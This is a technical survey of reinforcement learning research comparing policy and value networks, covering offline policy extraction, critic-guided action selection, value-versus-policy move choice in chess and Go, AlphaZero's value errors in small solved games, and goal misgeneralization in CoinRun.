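Poor generalisation makes a policy lag only if its value function holds up better in the same unfamiliar states. That isn't guaranteed: Grupen and colleagues found AlphaZero's largest value errors in tic-tac-toe positions that training rarely or never visited. Park and colleagues tried to put the value function to use in such states with two repairs. On-the-fly policy extraction (OPEX) nudges each action along the slope of the frozen value function:

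a ← a + β∇Q(s, a)

In the motor example, a step with β = 0.3 moves AWR's action from 0.33 to 0.61. The best β varied widely, from 0.0003 in the kitchen to 1 for the exorl robots. The other repair, test-time training, keeps adjusting the policy as the robot meets new states. It maximises the average of

Q(s, μ(s)) − β · KL(π_off ‖ π)

where π_off is the policy from offline training. The value function and π_off stay frozen.

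Neither repair uses new rewards, and OPEX needs only one extra line of code. Park and colleagues report that, across eight tasks, the two repairs often performed substantially better than both the unmodified policy and SfBC. The value function must therefore have contained useful information that the policy wasn't using. However, the unmodified policies came from AWR, so the repairs may have compensated for weak policy extraction as much as for poor generalisation.

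### Selecting and steering with a frozen critic

*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap more directly. A policy trained with the help of an IQL critic solved 32% of a set of simulated puzzle tasks. When the same critic picked the better of two actions sampled from that policy, the success rate rose to 64%. It reached 72% with four samples and was between 65% and 69% with eight to 32.

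In a block-moving environment, Lin and colleagues also checked that sampling alone does not help. A policy that only copied the data succeeded 7% of the time, both with one sample and when the program chose at random among 32. When the critic chose between two samples, the success rate rose to 69%. The robot makes this choice at every step, so modest improvements can add up. Success peaked at 77% with four samples and fell to 62% with 32. They think larger sets contain more unusual actions that the critic overrates.

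On the puzzles, a plain copy never succeeded alone but reached 78% when the critic chose among 16 samples. That is higher than the critic-trained policy's best result, although the difference is within the variation between runs. The finding does not fit well with Park and colleagues' advice to always use methods like DDPG+BC. One possible reason is that their copies had a simple bell-shaped distribution of actions, whereas Lin and colleagues used flow policies, which start from random noise and shape it into an action step by step. Flow policies can represent several distinct good actions, which gives the critic more to choose from. That can't be the whole explanation, because *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (2025) also found selection by the critic clearly better in a comparison that included simpler policies. In that study, the robots alternated between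 collecting data and retraining, and policies trained directly on the critic adapted poorly to the changing data.

*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that all use the same critic. The paper's own method leaves a flow policy unchanged and uses the critic's gradient to guide each step from noise to action. Over 20 tasks, it slightly outperformed the best of five methods that trained the policy on the critic. Adjusting only the finished action, as OPEX does, worked significantly worse. So did a variant that took the gradient at partly formed actions, which the critic had not been trained on. That variant found actions with very high estimated values that performed badly, so a policy sometimes does better by not choosing the action its critic rates highest.

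### Actors stuck on a local peak

DDPG trains its policy, or actor, by climbing the slope of Q, and the climb ends at the top of the nearest hill. Suppose Q has a peak of 0.4 at a = −0.5 and another of 0.9 at a = 0.7, with a valley between them. An actor that starts at −0.3 climbs the lower peak and stays there, even though the critic rates 0.7 much higher. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, define the shortfall as

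Δ(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ(s))

which is 0.5 here. Unlike most measures of the gap, this one needs no outside standard. It compares the actor with its own critic, and so cannot tell whether the critic is right.

Jain and colleagues created rugged landscapes by restricting simulated walking and balancing tasks so that only actions in certain regions had any effect. They then added more actors, each trained to maximize a version of Q that is flat wherever its value would fall below that of the best action found so far. This flattening removes some of the false peaks. The agent takes whichever of the actors' proposed actions the critic rates highest. In one comparison, adding actors raised the average return from 1,108 to 3,517 and roughly doubled the computing time.

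In one experiment to isolate the cause, an agent with three actors trained until it performed optimally, and then the two extra actors were removed. The remaining actor did much worse, although the critic's near-optimal values had not changed. Periodically resetting and retraining an ordinary actor did not help, which suggests that lasting effects of early training were not the cause. In the unrestricted versions of the tasks, where the Q-function is simpler, single actors also performed optimally.

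### From robot actions to tokens

Park and colleagues tested only continuous actions and caution that their advice may not apply directly to discrete ones. OPEX and DDPG+BC both use the slope of Q between actions, so neither works on tokens as written. No token lies halfway between "bad" and "person", so Q has no slope from one to the other. Test-time training could carry over if Q(s, μ(s)) were replaced with the policy's average value over tokens, Σ π(a|s)Q(s, a), which ordinary training methods can increase.

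The local peaks that Jain and colleagues describe mostly disappear in language models, because a language model gives each token its own probability instead of outputting a point on a continuous scale. The number of actions matters less than how the policy represents them. Jain and colleagues also found that local peaks were a problem in recommender systems with 10,000 items, where the actor outputs a point in a space of item descriptions and the program takes the nearest item.

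A token policy can still be slow to adopt a good token. For the usual softmax output, the slope of the average value with respect to a token's score (the number that softmax turns into a probability) is

π(a|s) · (Q(s, a) − V(s))

In the earlier example, where the better action b has a probability of 0.2 and an advantage of 0.24, the slope is 0.048. If b had a probability of 0.001, the slope would be about 0.0003, or 160 times smaller, even though b would be just as good. Lookahead avoids this problem because it ranks b first as soon as it evaluates b.

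*Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) points out that, with discrete actions, one can find the best by evaluating them all. This is possible in principle for tokens, but a network that scores only states needs a separate evaluation for each of the many thousands of possible next tokens. Restricting the choice to tokens to which the policy gives high probability makes value-guided decoding resemble SfBC, with the same limit that the value network can only select from the policy's candidates.

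Some weaknesses of weighted cloning carry over to language models. Fine-tuning a model on its own texts, with more weight on those that score well, also uses only positive weights, and most long openings in a collection of texts occur only once. Weighted cloning's inability to go beyond the range of recorded actions has no direct equivalent, because a distribution over tokens is not an average of tokens.

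Unfamiliar states are a problem for language models too, because each token becomes part of the context for the next, and one odd choice can lead to an unusual text. PPO reduces the problem by training on text that the current policy wrote, which the fixed datasets of offline reinforcement learning cannot provide. The critic trains on that same text, so when lookahead tries tokens that the policy rarely writes, the critic has to evaluate partial texts of a kind it has seldom trained on.

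## Choosing moves by value instead of policy in chess and Go

A chess position has about 30 legal moves, few enough for a program to evaluate the result of every one. The policy therefore has no influence on which moves the value network evaluates, whereas in text generation the policy usually supplies the candidates. Chess thus allows a clean comparison in which the same network plays some games using its policy head and others using its value head. Ruoss and colleagues made this comparison for AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (Lc0).

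### AlphaZero and Leela without search

The AlphaZero network in Ruoss and colleagues' study dates from 2020, has 27.6 million parameters and learned from 44 million games. The Leela network was T82, then the largest on the project's website. They call T82 convolutional, but *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which analyses the network's internal computation, identifies it as a transformer. T82 probably is a transformer, since the dimensions in its full name match those that Lc0's *Transformer Progress* lists for BT3, a transformer.

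Each network played in three ways: the policy player made the most probable move, the value player used one-step lookahead, and the search player ran 400 simulations of MCTS. These six players entered a tournament with two versions of Stockfish and three transformers that Ruoss and colleagues had trained. Every pair played 400 games, for a total of 22,000. The players also attempted 10,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, where a solution counts only if every move is correct.

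| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy | 1,777 ± 25 | 56.1% | 4.5 ms |
| AlphaZero, value | 1,992 ± 19 | 82.0% | 127.1 ms |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 ± 16 | 95.6% | 293.1 ms |
| Leela, policy | 2,292 ± 16 | 88.6% | 4.3 ms |
| Leela, value | 2,418 ± 16 | 95.9% | 116.8 ms |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 ± 20 | 99.6% | 116.1 ms |

AlphaZero's value player leads its policy player by 215 Elo, an expected score of 0.78 per game. Leela's value player leads by 126 Elo, an expected score of 0.67. Both leads are well outside the margins of error. Leela's value player also did better on Lichess, where it reached a rating of 2,318 compared with 2,224 for the policy player, although each played fewer than 50 games.

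Value play comes closer to full search on the puzzles than in full games. Searching with 400 simulations adds 693 Elo to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. Value play achieves 31% of that gain for AlphaZero and 22% for Leela. On the puzzles, it achieves about two thirds of the gain from search for both. Part of the reason may be that puzzles usually have a single winning move, and the position after that move often looks clearly better. A full game also includes many positions where several moves are almost equally good, and one mistake in 40 moves can lose it.

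The absolute ratings mean little outside this tournament. The largest transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained was rated 2,299 in the tournament but 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between engines, because the engines differ in their training and in whether they receive the history of the game. Neither problem affects a comparison between two players that use the same network in the same tournament.

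### Newer Leela networks

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with two other Leela networks of nearly equal size. Leela-CNN is convolutional, and Leela-CF is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. In a tournament with 200 games per pair, Leela-CF was rated 2,374 when it chose moves by policy and 2,466 when it chose them by value. Leela-CNN was rated 2,096 by policy and 2,168 by value. The leads of 92 and 72 Elo correspond to expected scores of 0.63 and 0.60. Each rating has a margin of error of 36 to 40 points, so the sizes of the leads are uncertain, but their direction agrees with the earlier results.

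The puzzle results are more consistent across networks. Monroe and colleagues used the same 10,000 puzzles, and in all four networks, choosing moves by value fails on roughly 60% fewer of them than choosing by policy.

| Network | Elo lead of value play | Puzzles failed by policy | Puzzles failed by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 215 | 43.9% | 18.0% |
| Leela T82 | 126 | 11.4% | 4.1% |
| Leela-CNN | 72 | 17.9% | 7.5% |
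| Leela-CF | 92 | 6.5% | 2.8% |

These are net figures, so the value player may still fail on some puzzles that the policy solves. The same transformer solved 95.4% of the puzzles in one study and 94.2% in the other, so the two studies seem to have scored them slightly differently. The Elo leads do not consistently grow as the policy gets weaker. AlphaZero has the weakest policy and the largest lead, but Leela-CNN has a weaker policy than T82 and a smaller lead.

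The Leela developers had found a similar difference earlier. Lc0 (2024) reports tests of the team's networks on Lichess puzzles rated between 2,200 and 2,800, using the same one-step method for value play. Choosing by value typically performed about 150 Elo better than choosing by policy, but was much slower. These are puzzle ratings, which reflect how often people solve each puzzle, so the difference doesn't translate directly into game results. A network can also have more than one policy. BT4, the newest transformer tested, has several policy heads, and the team chose one called "optimistic".

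Better puzzle solving doesn't guarantee better play. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, trained a copy of Leela-CF's policy on puzzles alone. Its accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 Elo, and it scored only 22% in 1,000 games against the original. Choosing moves by value might likewise have improved puzzle scores without improving play, so the tournament results are stronger evidence than the puzzle scores. They favour the value head in all four networks.

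### How much comes from extra computation

In Ruoss and colleagues' timings, value play was 28 times slower than policy play for AlphaZero and 27 times slower for Leela, because it evaluates every legal move. Leela's 400-simulation search took about as long as its value play but rated 440 Elo higher (an expected score of 0.93), so there was no practical reason to use value play on that setup.

The equal times are misleading because Ruoss and colleagues evaluated the positions after each move one by one, while the search must have processed many positions together. At 4.3 milliseconds each, 400 separate evaluations would have taken 1.7 seconds, but the search took 0.12. Value play used about 27 network evaluations per move, and the search used up to 400. If value play had also batched its positions, it would probably have been much faster than the search.

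It is hard to give the policy player as much computation as the value player. Running the same policy again on the same position produces the same move, and sampling many moves doesn't help without a way to choose among them. One alternative is to use the extra computation for a larger network. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer with 136 million parameters rated 234 Elo above the one with 9 million, and Monroe and colleagues estimate that it needs about 15 times as much computation per move. A larger network can therefore gain about as much strength as AlphaZero gained from value play, for a similar or smaller increase in computation. But these transformers predict action values rather than acting as policies. Neither tournament included the most relevant competitor, a policy network 20 or 30 times larger trained on the same games.

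Better network design can matter more than choosing moves by value or using more computation. Leela-CF's policy player was rated 206 Elo above Leela-CNN's value player, even though it used only 7.6 billion operations per move, compared with 249 billion for the value player.

Extra computation can't fully explain the value players' lead, though. If a value head's estimates were pure noise, evaluating 30 positions would amount to picking a move at random. The extra passes help only because the estimates carry information about which moves are good. The experiments don't establish whether a policy given comparable computation could have learned to use the same information.

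Search also reduces differences in strength between networks. Leela-CF led Leela-CNN by 278 Elo when both played by policy and by 298 when both played by value. When Monroe and colleagues ran both networks in the full engine, with equal time for each side, the lead was between 105 and 112 Elo. About half of those games were draws, which narrows the Elo gap, so search may account for only part of the drop.

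### How much comes from the next position

The value player also receives the position after each possible move, and if that position is checkmate, the result is known from the rules. The value players therefore probably never missed a mate in one, even if their value heads were poor.

For Leela-CF, this can explain very little. Miłosz and colleagues tested the network's policy on thousands of positions with a forced mate.

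| Moves to mate | Solved by Leela-CF's policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

The policy already finds almost every mate in one, so using the rules to detect checkmate can add almost nothing. The policy fails on longer mates, where one-step lookahead stops well before the game ends and the value head must rate the position as winning. AlphaZero's policy is much weaker and may miss more short mates, so the rules could account for more of its 215-Elo gap.

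Even without checkmate, the next position might be easier to judge than the current position plus a proposed move. In a relevant test, Ruoss and colleagues trained a state-value network, an action-value network and a policy that imitates Stockfish's best moves (behavioural cloning), each with 9 million parameters and 40 million training examples. Of the two value networks, only the state-value network receives the position after each move. Each pair of networks then played 200 games.

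| Network | Elo relative to cloning |
|---|---|
| State values | +264 ± 22 |
| Action values | +252 ± 22 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0 ± 24 |

The state-value and action-value networks perform equally well within the margin of error, so receiving the next position gave no measurable advantage. This makes sense for chess, where a move changes only a few squares and a transformer can learn to predict the result. The same finding would be less plausible in an environment where the next state is hard to predict. The test also doesn't show how much of the value networks' advantage over the cloned policy comes from extra computation, since both evaluate every legal move while the policy makes one pass.

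### What a best-move label leaves out

The state-value network's expected score of 0.82 against the cloned policy is a large difference for networks of equal size trained on the same number of examples. Ruoss and colleagues' main explanation is that a best-move label contains less information than a value, because it records only the top move and omits everything else Stockfish worked out.

Suppose Stockfish gives the three legal moves in a position winning chances of 60%, 59% and 5%. The cloned policy is trained with only the first move labeled correct, so its loss treats the second move, which is nearly as good, the same as the blunder. A network trained on values learns that the first two moves are almost equal and that the third is far worse. The cloned policy can still learn to avoid blunders, because they are rarely the best move, but a single label doesn't show how bad a blunder is.

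Another of their comparisons fits this explanation. They trained the state-value network and the cloned policy on almost the same number of examples, drawn from the same million games. The state-value network picked Stockfish's best move only slightly more often, in 58.5% of positions against 56.7%. But it solved 77.5% of the puzzles, against 65.7% for the cloned policy, and its Elo rating was 257 points higher. Its ranking of the legal moves was also closer to Stockfish's, with a rank correlation of 0.215 against 0.116. So it seems to have gained mainly by making less serious mistakes when it missed the best move.

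A difference in Stockfish computation can't explain why the cloned policy played worse than the state-value player. To label a position with its best move, Stockfish analyzed every legal move for 50 milliseconds, which took about 1.5 seconds in total, while a state value took only 50 milliseconds. The best-move labels therefore used about 30 times as much computation per position.

Ruoss and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training the policy on Stockfish's full distribution over moves, instead of only the best move, would largely close the gap. AlphaZero and Leela provide an indirect test because their policies already learn from full distributions, the share of search visits each move received. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* confirms that Leela's policy is trained this way. The policy and value heads learn from the same positions, so the value head doesn't have the advantage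 of more data. If anything, the policy has more detailed labels, since it learns from a distribution over every move in the position, while the value head learns from a single win, draw or loss for the whole game.

Leela's policies still rate 72 to 126 Elo below its value heads. This gap is smaller than the cloned policy's 264 Elo, which is consistent with fuller labels narrowing the gap without closing it. The comparison is loose, though, because the networks also differ in size, design and training data.

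Value labels also cause problems when a game is already won. Ruoss and colleagues gave every position with a forced mate a winning chance of 100%, so a mate in three and a mate in five had the same value. Because the networks also had no memory of earlier moves, they could switch between winning plans without completing any of them, and sometimes drew or lost. To work around this in games against people and other programs, the researchers used Stockfish as a check. If the network rated its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest.

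### A policy trained to play without search

Leela's policy is also at a disadvantage in this comparison because it is trained to guide a search. Miłosz and colleagues argue that visit shares are a noisy guide to the best move for a player who won't search afterwards. A search spreads some visits over several plausible moves to check them, and the policy learns to reproduce that spread. The training games also come from players that search, so a policy playing alone reaches positions its training covered less well.

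They tried to correct both problems by letting Leela-CF's network play against itself without search and using its own value head to judge the moves. The training signal for each move was

A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

where v is the expected score, from 0 to 1, for the player to move. If the network expects 0.55 before a move and gives the opponent 0.35 after it, then A = 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10, and training makes the move more likely. This is the same one-step estimate that a value player uses, applied during training. The method also penalises moving too far from the original policy, and the value head keeps learning.

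After 2,000 training steps, the best version of the retrained policy had gained about 17 Elo, plus or minus 8. Choosing moves by value had added 92 Elo to the same network in Monroe and colleagues' tournament. The ratings come from different sets of opponents, but the retrained policy clearly recovered only a small part of the difference. The 17-point gain may also be slightly inflated, since this version was the best of many that Miłosz and colleagues tried. But the run was short and used small learning rates, so it is weak evidence of how far a policy could eventually catch up.

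The puzzle results suggest that the policy is often close to the right answer. In 71% of the puzzles that Leela-CF's policy failed, it ranked the correct move second. In those cases, a value head only has to reverse the order of the policy's top two moves to find the solution.

### The components of AlphaGo

A Go position has about 250 legal moves, so one-step lookahead takes far more computation than in chess. DeepMind's papers on AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero rated raw policies and complete searches, but not a player that used one-step lookahead. The AlphaGo paper also removed components from the search one at a time.

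*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes a program that combines a policy network trained on human games, a value network and rollouts. In a rollout, a fast, crude policy plays a position to the end and the program records the winner. The full version averages the value network's estimate and the rollout's result. Versions without the policy network used a simpler policy, based on local patterns, to suggest moves to the search. Every version that searched had about five seconds per move on a single machine.

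| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2,890 |
| yes | no | yes | 2,416 |
| yes | yes | no | 2,177 |
| no | yes | yes | 2,077 |
| no | yes | no | 1,655 |
| yes, without search | no | no | 1,517 |
| no | no | yes | 1,457 |

Removing the value network from the full program lowered its rating by 474 Elo, removing the rollouts lowered it by 713, and removing the policy network lowered it by 813. By this measure, the policy network contributed the most. It mainly narrowed the search to plausible moves, which matters more with Go's 250 choices than with chess's 30. A policy can be very useful for narrowing the choice and still be worse than a value network at making the final decision, so this result is consistent with the chess experiments.

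Search with the value network alone rated 138 Elo above the policy network playing without search. This comparison differs from the chess one because the two Go networks learned from different games. The rated policy network learned from human games, while the value network learned to predict the results of games played by a stronger policy, which DeepMind made by training the human-trained policy further through self-play.

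The tournament did not include that stronger policy, but two other results allow a rough estimate of its rating. It won more than 80% of games against the human-based policy, which suggests about 1,760 Elo. It also won 85% against an older program, Pachi, which suggests about 1,600, or somewhat less because Pachi ran fewer simulations in that test than in the tournament. The value network's search, at 1,655, may therefore have been no better than the policy whose games the network was trained on. But that search also used the crude pattern-based policy to suggest moves, so the comparison doesn't show which network evaluated moves better.

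The stronger policy was worse at guiding the search than the human-based one. Silver and colleagues think this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best move. But the value network worked better when it learned from the stronger policy's games. One evaluation by this network was nearly as accurate as averaging the results of many games played out by that policy, and used 15,000 times less computation. A value network can thus condense the results of many complete games into one number, which helps explain how it could judge moves better than the policy that played those games.

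AlphaGo Zero dropped rollouts and evaluated positions with the value head alone. Its network without search rated 3,055 Elo, about as high as the complete AlphaGo of 2016, which rated 2,890 on one machine and 3,140 on many. Search was at least as useful with this much better policy. The full AlphaGo Zero rated 2,130 Elo above its policy alone, compared with 1,373 for the single-machine program in 2016.

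In their work on AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues did not directly test how much of that gain came from the value head. The closest evidence is their comparison of separate and shared policy and value networks, in which sharing added about 600 Elo to the program with search. Sharing also made the value estimates more accurate, which may have produced much of the improvement. But they attribute part of it to efficiency, because a shared network computes both outputs in one pass and leaves time for more simulations.

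## Cases where the policy is right and the value network is wrong

Researchers can check a value head directly against the true value of each position in small games that computers have solved, but not in chess or Go. In these small games, AlphaZero's value head makes some very large errors, including in positions where the policy picks the winning move.

### Won positions rated as lost

Grupen and colleagues trained AlphaZero on 500,000 games of tic-tac-toe, with 25 simulations per move. With search, it quickly learned to draw against a perfect opponent. They compared the value head's output with the true value of every legal position and found a squared error above 3 in about 4% of them. For a won position, worth +1, an error that large means an output below −0.73, which is a confident prediction of a loss.

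In one position shown in the paper, the policy chooses the winning move while the value head predicts a loss. The paper says this happens in many instances but gives no count.

The errors were largest in rarely visited positions, where the generalisation error, as Grupen and colleagues call it, averaged 1.44. A network that always output 0 would never have a squared error above 1, so the value head did worse on these positions than a constant output of 0 would have. One likely reason is that competent players seldom leave an immediate win on the board, so self-play produces few examples of such positions.

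Connect Four shows a similar pattern. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, sorted positions by how often AlphaZero's games reached them and checked the value head against a solver. The value head's error tended to be larger on rarer positions, even though these were easier for the solver. Frequent positions come early in the game and have a huge number of continuations, while rare ones tend to be near the end. The value head is therefore weakest where a short search can find the answer. Larger networks had smaller errors in Connect Four. In checkers and Oware, where many games lead to the same few endings, the largest networks became more accurate on those endings but less accurate on more important early positions.

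Frequent positions can also have misleading training labels. A player in a lost position may still win if the opponent blunders, and the label then records a win. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) examined 60 Connect Four self-play games by trained AlphaZero networks. Of 814 positions that were lost for the player to move under perfect play, that player went on to win 117, or 14%. Training on these games would train the value head to score those 117 positions as wins.

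The same games give reason to doubt that AlphaZero with search plays Connect Four perfectly, though Grupen and colleagues report that their own version does. Kong and colleagues' networks matched the solver's choice on 78.5% of moves, and all 60 games contained at least one mismatch. Their solver accepts only the fastest win or the slowest loss, so some mismatches don't change the result. But the 117 reversals show that the networks also gave up winning positions. The claim that the policy is right is therefore best supported in tic-tac-toe.

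### A wrong value can still give the right move

Search hides many of these errors. If a move completes a line in tic-tac-toe, the rules score the resulting position as a win, whatever the value head outputs for the position before it, so one-step lookahead would also find the move. A contradiction between the policy and the value of the current position therefore doesn't show that choosing moves with the value network would lead to bad play.

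Leela's chess network is a clear example of the opposite case, where the policy is wrong. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines 8,648 puzzles where an intermediate layer of the network produces the solution but the final policy selects another move. On average, the value head gives the player a 21.6% chance of winning before the move and 75.6% after the correct move. In 97.0% of these puzzles, it rates the position after the correct move higher than the one after the policy's move. The sample includes only puzzles that the policy fails, so the 97.0% figure does not describe chess positions in general.

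The low value before the move is also less of an error than it seems. A value network estimates results under a particular way of playing, and a policy that misses the win will often fail to win. Averaging the values of the next positions, weighted by the policy's probability for each move, tests this without an outside standard. For these puzzles the average winning chance is 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the value head gives directly, so the value head is roughly consistent with its own policy, though too pessimistic about perfect play.

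That defence does not hold for the tic-tac-toe position that Grupen and colleagues show. The policy picks the winning move in that position, so a correct estimate of its results would be high.

### What the divergence measures

Grupen and colleagues' measure of misalignment rests on the value-based move probabilities introduced earlier,

π_v(a|s) = exp(v(s′_a)) / Σ_b exp(v(s′_b))

where s′_a is the position after move a and v must be taken from the viewpoint of the player making the move. The misalignment is KL(π_p ‖ π_v), where π_p holds the search's visit shares. The measure therefore compares the value head with the search, which itself uses the value head, and leaves out the raw policy.

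In the larger games, they looked for positions that exposed the network's weaknesses. They had AlphaZero play itself 100,000 times in each game, always choosing the move its search rated least likely, and kept the endgame positions where the value head's squared error was above 1. This produced 10,241 positions in 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe, with an average divergence of 1.41, and 52,768 in Connect Four, with an average of 0.975.

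These figures are hard to interpret because the measure is not zero even when both outputs are right, as in the earlier example with five moves. Values lie between −1 and 1, so in the distribution computed from them, no move can be more than e², or about 7.4, times as likely as another. With one winning move, eight losing moves and perfect values, the winning move gets a probability of only 0.48. If the search correctly puts every visit on that move, the divergence is −ln 0.48, or 0.73. The table gives the divergence for other numbers of moves, again assuming the search is right.

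| Legal moves, one of them winning | Perfect values | All values equal | Values exactly reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 1.10 | 2.76 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 1.61 | 3.42 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 1.95 | 3.81 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 2.20 | 4.10 |

Ties can also inflate the divergence. If seven moves all win and the search selects one of them, perfect values give a divergence of 1.95, the same as values that carry no information. An average of 0.975 in Connect Four could therefore come from serious conflict, harmless ties or a mixture. The solved game confirms the value errors on these positions, but the divergence adds little evidence that the two outputs favour different moves.

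Nor is a divergence of zero desirable, because the search would then have to spend some of its visits on losing moves.

One of Grupen and colleagues' own results points to the same problem. They trained a version of AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe games that started from random positions, so it saw every position many times. Its value errors almost disappeared, but its divergence was higher than ordinary AlphaZero's. They conclude that accurate values can still be inconsistent with the policy. A simpler explanation is that the divergence measure penalises decisive search even when the values are correct.

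Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, avoid the problem by measuring value error and regret separately. Value error is the average distance between the network's output and the true value. Regret is the true value of a position minus the true value of the chosen move, so it is zero whenever the move is optimal, even if other moves are equally good. A value network that overrates every position by the same amount has a large value error but may have zero regret.

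### The VIS and VISA repairs

Both of Grupen and colleagues' repairs change the training data but not the loss. Value-informed selection (VIS) operates at each move.

1. Run the usual search and compute its visit shares, π_p.
2. Evaluate the position after each legal move and compute π_v.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below a fixed threshold, sample the move from π_p, and otherwise from π_v.

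The second repair, value-informed symmetric augmentation (VISA), uses the fact that rotating or mirroring a board doesn't change who is winning. For each position in a training game, it creates rotated and mirrored copies, and copies with the two players' pieces swapped. It then finds the copy whose estimated value differs most from the original's and adds both to the training data. If the pieces were swapped, the game's result changes sign.

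In ordinary tic-tac-toe, the two repairs together reduced the share of positions with a squared error above 3 from about 4% to 0.6%, and the generalisation error from 1.44 to 0.64. The results for the difficult positions in the larger games follow.

| Game | Divergence before | Divergence after | Value error before | Value error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe | 1.41 | 0.327 | 2.63 | 1.20 |
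| Connect Four | 0.975 | 0.425 | 2.36 | 1.29 |

The improvement is large, but the repaired networks are still poor on these positions. The positions are all won or lost, because a drawn position cannot have a squared error above 1. A network that always output 0 would therefore have an average squared error of 1 on them, which is lower than that of either repaired network.

The selection of positions also favours the repair, because Grupen and colleagues chose positions that ordinary AlphaZero had misjudged. A newly trained network would probably do better on them without the repair. This matters less in 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe, where three separately trained AlphaZero networks all misjudged the positions. The results for standard tic-tac-toe don't have this problem because they cover every legal position.

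VIS may work mainly by making games more varied. Because π_v is so flat, sampling from it often produces a move that neither the search nor the value head prefers. These moves lead to unusual positions, where the game's final result can correct the value head. A fair control would test this by replacing π_v with random moves at the same rate, but Grupen and colleagues do not report one.

Tying the policy and value outputs too closely together can also hurt performance. In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 9 × 9 Go network that used a single output for both the policy and the action values performed much worse than one with separate heads on a shared body, even though the two quantities are closely related.

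### What happens without search

AlphaZero's policy was not perfect in tic-tac-toe either. In the doctoral thesis *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) replayed the matches against the perfect opponent, sampling moves directly from the policy head. AlphaZero did considerably worse, though Grupen gives no figure. He calls search a "crutch" because the policy head only has to be good enough for search to correct it.

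Sampling may account for part of the drop. If a game contains four decisions where only one move keeps the draw, and the policy gives that move a probability of 90% each time, sampling will find all four moves in 66% of games. Always playing the most probable move would find them in every game. VIS and VISA together produced a much stronger policy head, but it still did not play perfectly.

These experiments therefore show that the value head is wrong in positions where the policy is right, but they don't show that the policy is the better player overall. Grupen tested the policy without search but did not report a matching test of the value head with one-step lookahead. In chess, that comparison favoured the value head.

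Boige and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence by training a value network with no policy, using approximate value iteration (AVI). The network plays by one-step lookahead, with some random moves. Its target for each position is the value of the best next position according to its own current estimates, whereas AlphaZero's target is the result of the whole game. The two methods used the same network body, to which AlphaZero adds a policy head, and the same number of training examples.

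AVI's values were more accurate than AlphaZero's in Connect Four and Hex on a 7 × 7 board, even when AlphaZero trained with 512 simulations per move. When Boige and colleagues replaced AlphaZero's values with AVI's and left the policy and the number of simulations unchanged, the search made fewer errors against a perfect opponent in both games. They infer that AlphaZero relies on its policy-guided search to make up for weak values.

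One-step lookahead on AVI's values was also nearly even with 512-simulation AlphaZero in Connect Four and beat it on average in Hex. Its average scores were −0.09 and +0.38, with a win counted as +1 and a loss as −1. It needed at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex. So the errors that Grupen and colleagues found probably come more from how AlphaZero trains its value head than from any general weakness of value networks in these games.

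### An actor and a critic that learned different things

In AlphaZero, an error in the value network can affect play through the search. PPO's critic doesn't affect play once training is over, so it can disagree with the policy and nothing in the system will respond. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied what the policy and the critic had each learned by placing a trained agent in situations unlike those it was trained in.

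Their main environment was CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The policy and the critic shared most of their network and trained with PPO on 100,000 levels.

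When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means the agent remains capable but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

To find out what the critic had learned, they compared its output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Even a perfect critic would give higher values near the end of a training level, because fewer dangers remain and the reward is closer, but it would lower its estimate when the coin was missing.

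They also mapped how strongly each pixel affected the critic's output. The end wall affected it at least as much as the coin did. This is weaker evidence because they found it hard to tell from the maps whether an object raised or lowered the value.

In a further test, Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the end wall. In a typical run, the critic's value peaked when the agent was just left of the wall and fell after it had passed through. The agent kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, whereas a policy that followed the critic's values would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. The policy had learned something like "move right" and the critic had learned to expect reward at the wall, so neither had learned to track the coin.

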